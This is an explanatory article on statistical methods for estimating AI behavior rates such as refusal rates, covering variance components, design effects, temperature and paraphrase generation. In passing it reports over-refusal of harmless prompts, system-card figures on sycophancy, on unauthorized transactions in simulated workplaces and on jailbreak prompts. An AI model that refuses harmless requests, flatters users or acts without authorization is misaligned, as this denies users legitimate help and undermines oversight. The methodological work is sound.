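# Estimating AI behavior rates from many prompts: sampling designs and sources of variance

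## Behavior rates and their two sources of variance

A behavior rate is the probability that an AI model shows a defined behavior, averaged over a stated population of prompts at stated settings. The behavior may be refusing to answer, complying with a harmful request, or some form of misbehavior a researcher has defined beforehand. Developers and outside testers use these rates to compare models and to check whether a safety measure works. To estimate a rate, they usually send the model a set of prompts, have a judge (an automated classifier, usually another language model) label each response, and report the share of responses that show the behavior.

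That share is uncertain for two reasons. First, a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities it computes as it goes, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a full answer the next time. Second, the tester's prompts are only a few of the many that people might send. Collecting more responses to the same prompts reduces the first uncertainty but not the second. A tester who confuses the two can easily report an error bar three times too small.

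### Requests, wordings and prompts

A *request* (an *item* in the literature on testing) is what a person asks for, such as how to open their own front door lock after losing the key. The same request can have different *wordings*, which vary in paraphrase and in format, such as numbered steps. "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" is one wording, and "I'm locked out of my house. Give me numbered steps for opening the lock" is another. A *template* is a reusable frame that accepts any request, for instance "You are a home repair assistant. Answer this question:" followed by the question. A *prompt* is the exact text the model receives, one request in one wording, and a *response* is one output the model samples for that prompt.

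Suppose a tester sends the first prompt 20 times and gets 6 refusals. Then 30% is an estimate of its *per-prompt rate*, the probability that the model refuses when given that exact text. The second prompt might get 1 refusal in 20. The model's refusal rate is instead an average over a *target population*, the set of prompts that the rate describes, such as every household question that sounds a little like a crime. The refusal rate has no definite value until the tester names that population.

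Intermediate rates of this kind do occur. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. (Larsen varied the model's randomness setting across the 20 runs, so some of that variation reflects the setting and not chance at one setting.)

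### Splitting the variance

Score each response as Y = 1 if it shows the behavior and Y = 0 if it does not. Write p for the per-prompt rate of a randomly chosen prompt, and π for the behavior rate, the average of p over the target population. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a single outcome into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) is the *prompt-level variance*, which measures how much per-prompt rates differ from one prompt to the next. The other part, E[p(1 − p)], is the *sample-level variance*, which averages the variance of a yes/no outcome, p(1 − p), over prompts. For a single prompt, p(1 − p) is zero when the model always or never refuses and peaks at 0.25 when it refuses half the time.

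The prompt-level variance, Var(p), and the sample-level variance, E[p(1 − p)], always add up to π(1 − π), since the first equals E[p²] − π² and the second equals π − E[p²]. The overall rate therefore determines the total variance but not how it splits between the two. For example, two models that both refuse 10% of the time have a total variance of 0.09. If one refuses every prompt with probability 10%, all of its variance is sample-level. If the other always refuses 10% of prompts and never refuses the rest, all of its variance is prompt-level. Retrying a refused prompt would work 90% of the time with the first model and never with the second.

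Real tests show milder versions of this contrast. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, a group of language models averaged about 83% correct on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on any single question in the table set, but their accuracy varied more between questions than it did in the fallacy set. NIST calls these two parts within-question and between-question variance, while Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the same parts prediction variance and data variance.

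A tester who collects one response per prompt can estimate the total variance but not how much of it comes from each source. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs per condition for a similar reason, because noise between runs can't be separated from other variation with only one run. Even with repeated responses, the observed shares vary more across prompts than the true rates do, because each share carries its own sampling noise. If every prompt had a true rate of 10%, shares based on 20 responses each would still have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from sampling noise from the observed variance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, applies the same correction to estimates of model ability.

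### Intraclass correlation and design effect

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of total outcome variance that lies between prompts:

ICC = Var(p) / [Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]]

The ICC is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 for the model that refuses every prompt with probability 10%, and 1 for the model that always refuses the same tenth of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in between, where per-prompt rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The prompt-level variance is then 1/12 and the sample-level variance is 1/6, so the ICC is 1/3.

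From the ICC follows the price of asking the same prompt repeatedly. Take m responses to each prompt. The variance of their mean contains m terms for the responses' own variances and m(m − 1) terms for pairs of responses, each pair contributing the ICC times the total variance. Collecting these terms gives the variance that m independent responses would have, multiplied by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

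Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective number of responses, which is how many independent responses would be equally informative. The formula assumes that the tester drew the prompts independently and took the same number of responses from each.

Medical researchers use this formula when they randomize whole groups of patients instead of individuals. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* notes that large groups can increase the required sample considerably even when the ICC is small. With 20 responses per prompt, an ICC of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.95, which means the variance almost doubles.

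For language models, the correlation can be far higher than that. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured it for models that rated the same items ten times, under 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Because these are judges' ratings, the figures do not apply directly to refusals, but they suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable ICC to use in an example.

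For yes/no outcomes, the formula above needs the ICC of the observed zeros and ones. Logistic models can instead yield an ICC on a hidden log-odds scale, which is a different quantity. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* specifies the observed-scale version for its yes/no outcomes.

### An example with 1,000 responses

Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts to a model, collects 20 responses to each, and finds that 100 of the 1,000 responses are refusals. The estimated refusal rate is 10%. If about nine of the prompts drew a refusal 55% of the time and the others never did, the ICC would be roughly 0.5.

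The tester can express the estimate's uncertainty as a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. The test of such a method is its *coverage*, how often its intervals contain the true value, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% interval.

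| | Treating responses as independent | Allowing for the 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.09 / 1,000 = 0.00009 | 0.00009 × 10.5 = 0.000945 |
| Standard error | 0.95 points | 3.07 points |
| 95% interval | 8.1% to 11.9% | 4.0% to 16.0% |
| Effective number of responses | 1,000 | about 95 |

The narrow interval is badly wrong. Its half-width is only about 0.6 of the correct standard error, so its coverage is roughly 45% by the normal approximation. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way because answers to the same question are not independent draws. A clustered standard error corrects this by allowing outcomes within a prompt to be correlated.

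More responses to the same prompts would hardly help. The prompt-level variance here is 0.045. Dividing it by the 50 prompts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.0 points, even with unlimited responses. If the tester had used the same 1,000 calls on 1,000 independently drawn prompts, with one response each, the standard error really would have been 0.95 points.

### Where the ideas come from

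Survey researchers have long faced this problem. To save travel, a survey organization may pick a limited number of villages or city blocks and interview several households in each. Neighbors resemble one another, so the tenth interview on a block adds less information than the first. Leslie Kish named the design effect in the 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. In the refusal example, prompts correspond to blocks and responses to households. Educational testing has a similar problem, because a student's mark depends on which questions were asked and who graded them. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory to address it in 1963 and published a book on the theory in 1972; Robert Brennan's 2001 book is the other standard reference. The theory estimates a separate *variance component* for each source of variation, such as questions or graders, and then projects how precise a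 different design would be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to language models and also borrows from survey methodology. Applying it to behavior rates takes some care, because a school exam is meant to measure differences between students, while an estimate of one model's behavior rate involves only one "student". Differences between requests then count as error if the target population is wider than the requests tested.

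### Crossed and nested designs

Generalizability theory also has terms for ways to combine requests and wordings. In a *crossed* design, the tester applies every template to every request, while in a *nested* design, each request has its own wordings.

| Request | Crossed | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Open a lock without the key | Templates A, B, C | Wordings 1, 2, 3 |
| Get rid of a wasps' nest | Templates A, B, C | Wordings 4, 5, 6 |
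| Dispose of old medicines | Templates A, B, C | Wordings 7, 8, 9 |

Repeated responses are nested within prompts in either case, because the seventh response to one prompt has no particular connection to the seventh response to another.

The choice affects which errors average out. Let there be N requests, V wordings or templates per request and R responses per prompt. For a crossed design the variance of the estimated rate is

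σ²(request)/N + σ²(template)/V + σ²(request × template)/(NV) + σ²(sampling)/(NVR)

and for a nested design

σ²(request)/N + σ²(wording within request)/(NV) + σ²(sampling)/(NVR)

The interaction term, request × template, covers cases where a template raises refusals for some requests and lowers them for others. In the crossed formula, the template term is divided only by V. If templates shift the refusal rate up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with a single template has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many requests it contains. With four templates, the minimum is 1.5 points. Using new wordings for each request avoids this minimum, because their effects average out across requests. Crossing, however, lets the tester compare templates on the same requests and so measure each template's effect directly.

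In Messing's simulations, when the analyst left out such shared terms, ordinary intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. This happened because the intervals shrank while the error from the choice of prompt and judge stayed the same.

The example with 1,000 responses assumed 50 independently drawn prompts. If the prompts had instead been 10 requests crossed with 5 templates, those sharing a request or a template would also be correlated, and a design effect that accounts only for clustering by prompt would generally be too small.

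### Why temperature zero does not help

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same response to a given prompt every time. This seems to remove sample-level variance without any drawback.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sample-level variance but can increase prompt-level variance, as an example from Miller shows. A model answers true/false questions with one token, and its probability of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the prompt-level variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, which triples the prompt-level variance to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so a tester with one response per question gains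 nothing. A tester who could have averaged 20 responses per question at normal temperature loses precision, because the standard error at temperature zero is about 65% larger.

Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the average. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the mean score rises from 2/3 at normal temperature to 3/4 at zero. Rare behaviors could disappear entirely. If a single token decides the outcome, a model that refuses every prompt with probability 10% would never refuse at temperature zero. The effect on longer responses is harder to predict because, as Messing points out, always taking the top token can lock in an early choice that does not reflect the wider distribution of answers.

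Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical output. Across five runs, Larsen's models received different labels on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature one. Some of this variation came from the judge. For one model, judge noise alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts with differing labels. Much of the rest probably comes from the computation itself. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause on shared servers is changing load. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly.

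Some models do not let users change the temperature. In the developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has no sampling parameters.

Where testers can lower the temperature, doing so makes repeated runs of a prompt more consistent but does not reduce the variation between prompts, so the consistency is easy to misread. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of learners' writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about .93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When other equally acceptable prompts and models were counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was .74. Miller recommends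 keeping the temperature at the setting one wants to study and averaging several responses per prompt.

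## Which variation the error bar should cover: three views

In the example of 1,000 responses to 50 prompts, the interval of 4.0% to 16.0% assumes that the tester wants to estimate the refusal rate for household questions beyond those 50. Some evaluators make a narrower claim, about the 50 prompts alone, and count only the variation between repeated runs. Others make a broader claim and want the error bar to cover the tester's choices as well, since another competent tester would have worded the requests differently or picked another judge.

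The same data can support all of these claims, but with very different precision. Suppose the tester put every request into one template, and this model's refusal rate varies across templates with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the rate describes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Prompts, judge, settings | These 50 prompts | 0.7 points | 8.7% to 11.3% |
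| Responses and requests | Template, judge, settings | Similar requests in this template | 3.1 points | 4.0% to 16.0% |
| Responses, requests and templates | Judge, settings | Similar requests in comparable templates | 5.0 points | 0.1% to 19.9% |

Each row adds one term to the variance: 0.045/1,000 from chance in the responses, 0.045/50 from the choice of 50 requests, and 0.04² from the choice of one template. The widest interval nearly reaches zero, where the normal approximation works badly, so its exact endpoints are not very reliable. Treating all 1,000 responses as independent gave a standard error of 0.95 points, which is too wide for a claim about the 50 prompts and too narrow for any broader claim.

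### Holding the prompts fixed

A developer who retrains a model may want to know whether it now refuses the same 50 prompts more often. Software engineers call this a regression test. Because the prompts are fixed, the error bar should cover only chance variation in the responses. With 20 responses per prompt from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 percentage points, and a rise of two points is just large enough to detect. A single prompt that the old version never refused and the new version always refuses would produce that rise. This would be a real change, and the developer could look up the prompt responsible, but it would be weak evidence that the new version refuses more household questions in general.

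Sometimes the rate is meant to describe only a fixed set of prompts, such as 50 questions that a bank's chatbot must answer. If the bank's list instead had 200 questions and the tester drew 50 of them at random, the prompt-level part of the variance would be multiplied by the untested share, three quarters, and the standard error would be 2.7 points. Survey researchers call this adjustment the finite population correction. When the tester has covered the whole list, the prompt-level part is zero and the standard error is 0.7 points. Fixed prompts are therefore the case where the sample is the whole target population.

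Many published error bars have this form, even when readers are likely to interpret them more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, gives 95% intervals for capability tests scored by how often a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI computed them with a bootstrap, which recalculates a score many times on data redrawn from the original results. OpenAI redrew the model's attempts within each problem, but not the problems themselves. It warns that this can produce "overly tight confidence intervals", particularly when a model has had few attempts at a problem and nearly always passes or fails it.

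That warning applies even to a claim about the fixed problems. If a model fails all four attempts at a problem, every redraw also contains four failures, so the problem adds no uncertainty. But a model with a true success rate of 30% on that problem would fail all four attempts about a quarter of the time. With one attempt per problem, the interval would have zero width.

The same card includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that ran each of its question sets ten times. On one virology test the model scored 41.4%, plus or minus 1.7 points. The 1.7 is the standard deviation across runs, so it describes how much the score varies from one run to the next. The standard error of the ten-run mean is about 0.5 points. Neither number includes variation from the choice of questions.

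Messing lists several other cases. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI agents on machine learning research, report standard errors across repeated runs, and the testing company Vals.ai estimates its error similarly. SWE-bench and Tau-bench report no interval. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. This advice is sound whenever readers are interested in more than the tested items.

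For refusals and misbehavior, OpenAI's cards are less explicit. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI attributes some differences in models' rates of disallowed content to "natural noise" and calls others statistically significant, but doesn't describe the test alongside them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The accompanying explanation doesn't specify whether those intervals cover only variation between reruns or also variation from the choice of prompts.

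Another table in the GPT-6 Astra card gives rates of misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces, but no intervals. Before OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for approval, the overall rate was 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. A gap that large may well exceed even a wider error bar. With the policy, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 4.6%, and a reader can't tell from the table whether that difference is meaningful.

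### Treating the prompts as a sample

Most people who read a refusal rate want to know how the model will treat requests beyond the tester's 50 prompts, including their own. To study the underlying skill rather than the particular questions, Miller assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". Both the questions and the responses are then random, while the template, the judge and the model's settings stay fixed. The interval supports a claim about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

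*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives the two targets separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. For refusals, these would be the rate on these 50 prompts and the rate on all prompts like them. Both estimates are 10% in this example, so it is easy to publish the number without deciding which rate it is meant to estimate.

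The two targets need different intervals, and testers who use the wrong one can report an interval that is too wide or too narrow. Many testers compute a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, which published the report by Keller and colleagues, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the results show that one model did better on those questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

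NIST leaves the choice of target to the evaluator, though it calls generalized accuracy a reasonable measure for the common case where evaluators want to make broader statements. It also asks them to state which target they chose. (The report's mixed models, a more elaborate way to estimate generalized accuracy, narrow the interval further at the cost of extra assumptions.)

Testers can easily confuse having a limited number of prompts with caring only about those prompts. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), a paper on collecting several responses per prompt, treats prompts as random by modeling the difficulty of each as a draw from an unknown distribution. It then notes that benchmarks are typically fixed and analyzes only what happens as the number of responses grows. This is reasonable as advice on spending a budget, since a tester may have no more prompts to add. But if the target is the wider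 distribution, the error bar should still include the variance from having drawn these particular prompts.

### Counting the choice of wording and judge

Even a test that samples its requests well can depend on one arbitrary template. A task can be phrased in countless ways, but benchmarks commonly use only one. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with large sets of paraphrased instructions. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one valid paraphrase and ninth under another. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the swings may differ in size for current models. The argument for including wording in the error bar does not depend on their exact size. If another evaluator could reasonably have used the other paraphrase, a claim about the model should allow for that.

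Messing puts the argument into a statistical model that treats items and prompt variants as random, because the goal is an estimate that covers all the items and prompts a tester might have drawn. The variants must keep the task, answer format and scoring the same, so that they are interchangeable versions of one measurement. Messing treats temperature and the judge model as fixed effects, arguing that researchers usually choose a judge deliberately, without meaning to generalize to a population of judges, and that temperature is more like a dose than something to sample.

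In one simulation, Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Language models acted as judges, and the target was the average result over three judges and five prompt variants. Intervals based on one judge and one variant had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. Coverage declined in the same way in Messing's other simulations.

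Messing's own intervals can be too wide when the target is a fixed panel of judges. The model treats the judges as fixed, but the interval formula includes variance for generalizing to new ones, so coverage is between 99% and 100% instead of the intended 95%. For this target, Messing recommends holding the variants and judges fixed and resampling only the matches.

Whether judges are treated as fixed can matter a lot. In Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' writing, three models rated each text using four prompts. The reliability of the average rating was .93 when the three models were treated as a sample of capable models, and .98 when they were treated as a fixed panel. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about how this panel would rate the texts, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

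Generalizing across judges also adds error, because some judges systematically favor some models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only additional judges reduce this error. If the effect has a standard deviation of 2 points for each model and is independent between models, a comparison using a single judge cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 5.5 points, however many prompts it uses. With four judges, the limit falls to about 2.8 points.

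Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, compares all three kinds of interval. The leaderboard's published intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing added an interval that treats the tasks as a sample, and another that also covers variation between *harnesses*, the software that supplies an agent's system prompt, tools and control loop. The data were 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Once Messing included harness variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

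The size of the harness effect makes the result believable, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models perform equally and neighbors in a ranking are the hardest models to tell apart. Messing estimates that the fit between a model and a harness shifts the model's score with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these shifts are independent, they alone give the gap between two models tested under a single harness a standard error of about 5 points. A gap of less than about 10 points could then come from the choice of harness. A company that will only use that harness can ignore this error, because its claim is only about that one.

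Mizrahi and colleagues make a similar distinction between users. Someone developing a language model may want to know how robustly it performs across many templates. Someone building a product will look for the best template and keep it, so the average over templates doesn't matter to them. On one benchmark, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best template, but did worse on average across templates. Variation between templates therefore belongs in the error bar when the claim is about the model, but not when it is about one product with a settled prompt.

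Developers who can choose the template can also pick a flattering result. If the refusal rate varies across templates with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the table, a developer who tries five templates and publishes the lowest rate will understate the mean rate across templates by about 4.7 points on average. Messing calculates the same kind of gain for a developer who enters 27 versions of a model in Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score. If one judge model and one prompt replaced the human voters, the expected gain would be 56 points on the site's rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut it to 32. No error bar corrects for this selection, but one that includes template and judge variation shows how large its effect could be.

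### When nobody drew the prompts at random

One objection to generalizing from the tested prompts is that the mathematics relies on random sampling, and nobody drew the prompts at random. Test writers often invent their prompts or keep the ones that cause trouble. OpenAI built one set of tests in the GPT-6 Astra card around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. For the jailbreak tests in that card, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to refuse less often. An interval around such a rate might describe other prompts produced by the same procedure, but it cannot describe the requests of ordinary users.

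Miller openly treats the super-population as hypothetical, and the interval can be useful even if nobody drew the prompts at random. It estimates how far the score would have moved if the same process had produced a different set of similar prompts. This assumes the prompts are interchangeable, which a tester can partly check, for example by looking for groups written from the same source. Reporting the narrower interval instead answers the objection only if the claim is also limited to these 50 prompts. If the 50 prompts are unrepresentative, the uncertainty about other prompts is larger than 3.1 points, and reporting 0.7 understates it even more.

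Varied prompts help to some extent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, notes that more diverse test items support broader inferences because they are less likely to share the same quirks. But a varied set can still contain far too many rare requests and too few common ones. The guidance also mainly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a behavior rate measures, and it does not cover how to interpret results.

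The best reply is to draw prompts or conversations at random from a real population wherever one exists. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, on a random sample of responses from real traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with the latest GPT-4o model among free users and 75% less prevalent among paid users. The average sycophancy score also fell, from 0.145 to 0.052, in a separate test on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic. This agreement is some evidence that a constructed test can track real use, at least when comparing two models.

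Real traffic from one group of users may not represent another. OpenAI also simulated how GPT-6 Astra would behave on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and cautions that the results are less informative about outside users, whose tasks differ. Error bars also don't account for kinds of prompts missing from the sample. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech, which would yield a precise estimate that covers only part of toxicity. Some researchers conclude that absolute rates are the wrong target and instead measure how changes to a prompt change behavior.

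The objection is harder to answer for templates than for requests. A company can sample its users' requests from a log, but no log contains every template that a reasonable tester might have written. Even if testers agreed on a population of templates, they would usually have only a few with which to estimate its spread. With four templates and a true standard deviation of 4 points, the estimated standard deviation would fall between about 1.1 and 7.1 points in 95% of tests, even if the tester knew each template's average exactly. A tester with one template cannot estimate the spread, and must either borrow a figure from similar tests or state that the interval applies only to that template.

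## How studies generate and check paraphrases and formats

A tester who wants an error bar to include variation from wording needs several wordings of each request, and usually has to produce them. As with invented prompts, the error bar then covers only wordings that the same process could have produced, so its relevance to real use depends on how closely that process imitates real users.

Most testers start from existing prompts (the seeds) and use a program or a language model to vary them. They then filter the results and ask people to check a sample. The variance formula depends on what they vary. Rewriting templates leads to a crossed design, and rewriting individual requests leads to a nested one.

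### Rewriting the template

For their 2024 study of 20 models, Mizrahi and colleagues rewrote the instruction templates of 25 tasks. Ten were simple word puzzles from a benchmark called LMENTRY, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, and 15 were harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The benchmarks' own templates served as seeds, three per LMENTRY task and one per BIG-bench Hard task. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then wrote new templates in three ways:

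- It rephrased a seed template directly.
- It described the task first and then wrote templates to fit the description.
- In three separate calls, it described the task, wrote an instruction with the help of sample inputs and outputs, and turned that instruction into a template.

An annotator from the research group read every new template and removed those that were incoherent or irrelevant to the task. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written 2,399 templates for LMENTRY and 2,600 for BIG-bench Hard, and the annotator accepted 90% and 84% of them. No method was best on both benchmarks. Describing the task first gave the most valid templates on LMENTRY (96%) and the fewest on BIG-bench Hard (81%). Counting the seeds, about 219 valid templates per task remained for LMENTRY and 147 for BIG-bench Hard. (Mizrahi and colleagues give averages of 240 and 175, which match the counts before filtering.)

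A second annotator checked 15 templates from each task, 375 in all. The annotators agreed on 95% of the LMENTRY templates and 92% of the others. Annotators who accept most templates will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for LMENTRY but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard.

Manual checking still matters when estimating a behavior rate, although Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the automatic method works well enough to make it unnecessary. Suppose 15% of a tester's templates are so garbled that the model never refuses, while every valid template gives a refusal rate of 10%. The average falls to 8.5%, and the rates vary across templates with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, even though the choice among valid wordings has no effect.

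Mizrahi and colleagues also used human-written paraphrases for 14 further tasks, to check whether the sensitivity to wording came from machine-written templates or from models having seen some templates in training. The ranking of the models still changed with the wording on many of these tasks.

### Rewording requests that only sound dangerous

Changing the template leaves the wording of the request unchanged, but a refusal can depend on a single word in the request. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces ParaGuard, a set of prompts built to find harmless requests that a model accepts in one phrasing and refuses in another.

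They merged three public benchmarks of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, removed duplicates and drew 2,000 seeds at random. Each seed received five variants. Some changed the vocabulary or the level of formality, some rewrote the sentence more freely, and some made a keyword milder or harsher, as when "get rid of a wasps' nest" becomes "destroy a wasps' nest". Each variant then had to pass three automatic checks:

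- **Same intent.** A small language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the variant and the seed had to be at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum.
- **Real rewriting.** The overlap in characters between variant and seed could be at most 0.90.
- **Harmlessness.** A combined safety score from three classifiers had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

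The final set has 10,724 prompts. Since 2,000 seeds with five variants each would make 12,000, about a tenth are missing. Anonto and colleagues do not name the model or program that wrote the variants or describe any human check of whether each variant kept the seed's intent.

The researchers' own analysis suggests that some prompts did not keep the seed's meaning. They sorted the prompts by similarity to the seed and by shared words, and described one group of 436, all of which had passed the similarity check, as sharing words with the seed while drifting in meaning.

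The seeds also differ somewhat from ordinary user prompts. One of the three source benchmarks, OR-Bench, consists of harmful prompts that a pipeline rewrote repeatedly until language models judged them harmless, so ParaGuard's variants of them paraphrase text that had already been rewritten. Anonto and colleagues also placed every prompt in the same safety template, so ParaGuard varies the wording of requests but not the template.

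### Typos, padding and added text

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of change to existing benchmark questions, most of them multiple-choice. Simple programs make the word-level and padding changes, and GPT-4o writes the paraphrases.

| Group | Changes | Default strength | "How do I pick the lock?" might become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted function words, split or merged words, extra spaces | Typos: 50% chance per word; splits and merges: 30% per word | "How do I pcik teh lock?" |
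| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the text | Five characters at each end | The same question inside five pairs of quotation marks |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | Applied once | "You are a locksmith. How do I pick the lock?" |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewriting | Applied once | "What is the way to open this lock with a pick?" |

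These settings work well as a stress test but don't represent typical users, since few people misspell half their words or type five quotation marks before a question. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a more aggressive set of changes would automatically raise their measure of sensitivity, and they recommend using the measure only to compare models on the same set. An average over the 15 changes would have the same limitation as an estimate of a behavior rate, because nobody knows how often each change appears in real prompts.

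To check that a change preserved the meaning, Romanou and colleagues asked whether the correct answer was still the same and whether the question still contained everything needed to reach it. Badly written text could pass this test as long as a reader could still answer the question. They report that 99.8% of judged cases kept all crucial information.

That figure comes from 2,400 cases that GPT-5 judged, 100 for each combination of six benchmarks and four word-level changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. It does not cover padding, augmentation or paraphrases. GPT-5 found five failures, such as a split in "greater than" that altered the logic of a question, or a missing "of" that made a quantity ambiguous. All five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of change, which together account for at most 400 cases. The failure rate among those cases was at least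 1.25%, about six times the overall rate.

Three experts also labeled 35 cases per combination, and they agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Because GPT-5 labeled almost no cases as failures, the experts must have labeled roughly 6% as failures. Unless the experts saw an unusually difficult sample, the share of changes that kept the meaning may be nearer 94% than the 99.8% implied by GPT-5's labels.

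In a separate check, Romanou and colleagues had three annotators rate the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. They also included some deliberately bad paraphrases to anchor the low end of the scale and check that the annotators rated consistently. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, rated them too, but the rank correlation between its scores and the human ratings was only moderate, at 0.45. The human ratings are the better evidence, though a paraphrase can be excellent English and still change something that affects a model's response.

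### When wordings are interchangeable

Averaging over wordings makes sense if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing results, the tester has no reason to expect one wording to give a higher rate than another. Messing requires exchangeable wordings to have the same task, content, level of reasoning, answer format and scoring, but allows word choice, sentence structure and framing to differ.

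The random sample of wordings should therefore include only some of what testers call format. Line breaks and the order of two sentences can vary freely. Asking for structured data instead of plain text, or for step-by-step reasoning instead of an immediate answer, changes what the test measures. Messing treats such choices as fixed settings. A tester who wants to study them should report a rate for each setting.

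Two prompts can make the same basic request and still differ in more than wording. "I'm locked out of my house. Give me numbered steps for opening the lock" adds an innocent reason and a particular answer format to "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" If a model refuses only the shorter prompt, the added reason may explain the difference. To study wording alone, the tester would have to put the reason in both prompts or in neither.

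A single template that breaks these conditions can account for the whole measured effect of wording. Suppose a tester puts a multiple-choice exam into five templates, one of which doesn't ask the model to answer with a letter. Some responses to that template reach the length limit before giving a scorable answer, and the tester marks them wrong.

With so few templates, one outlier has a large effect. If the faulty template gives a score of 60% and the other four each give 80%, the estimated standard deviation across templates is 8.9 points, and the standard error of the five-template average is 4 points. Without the faulty template, both are zero.

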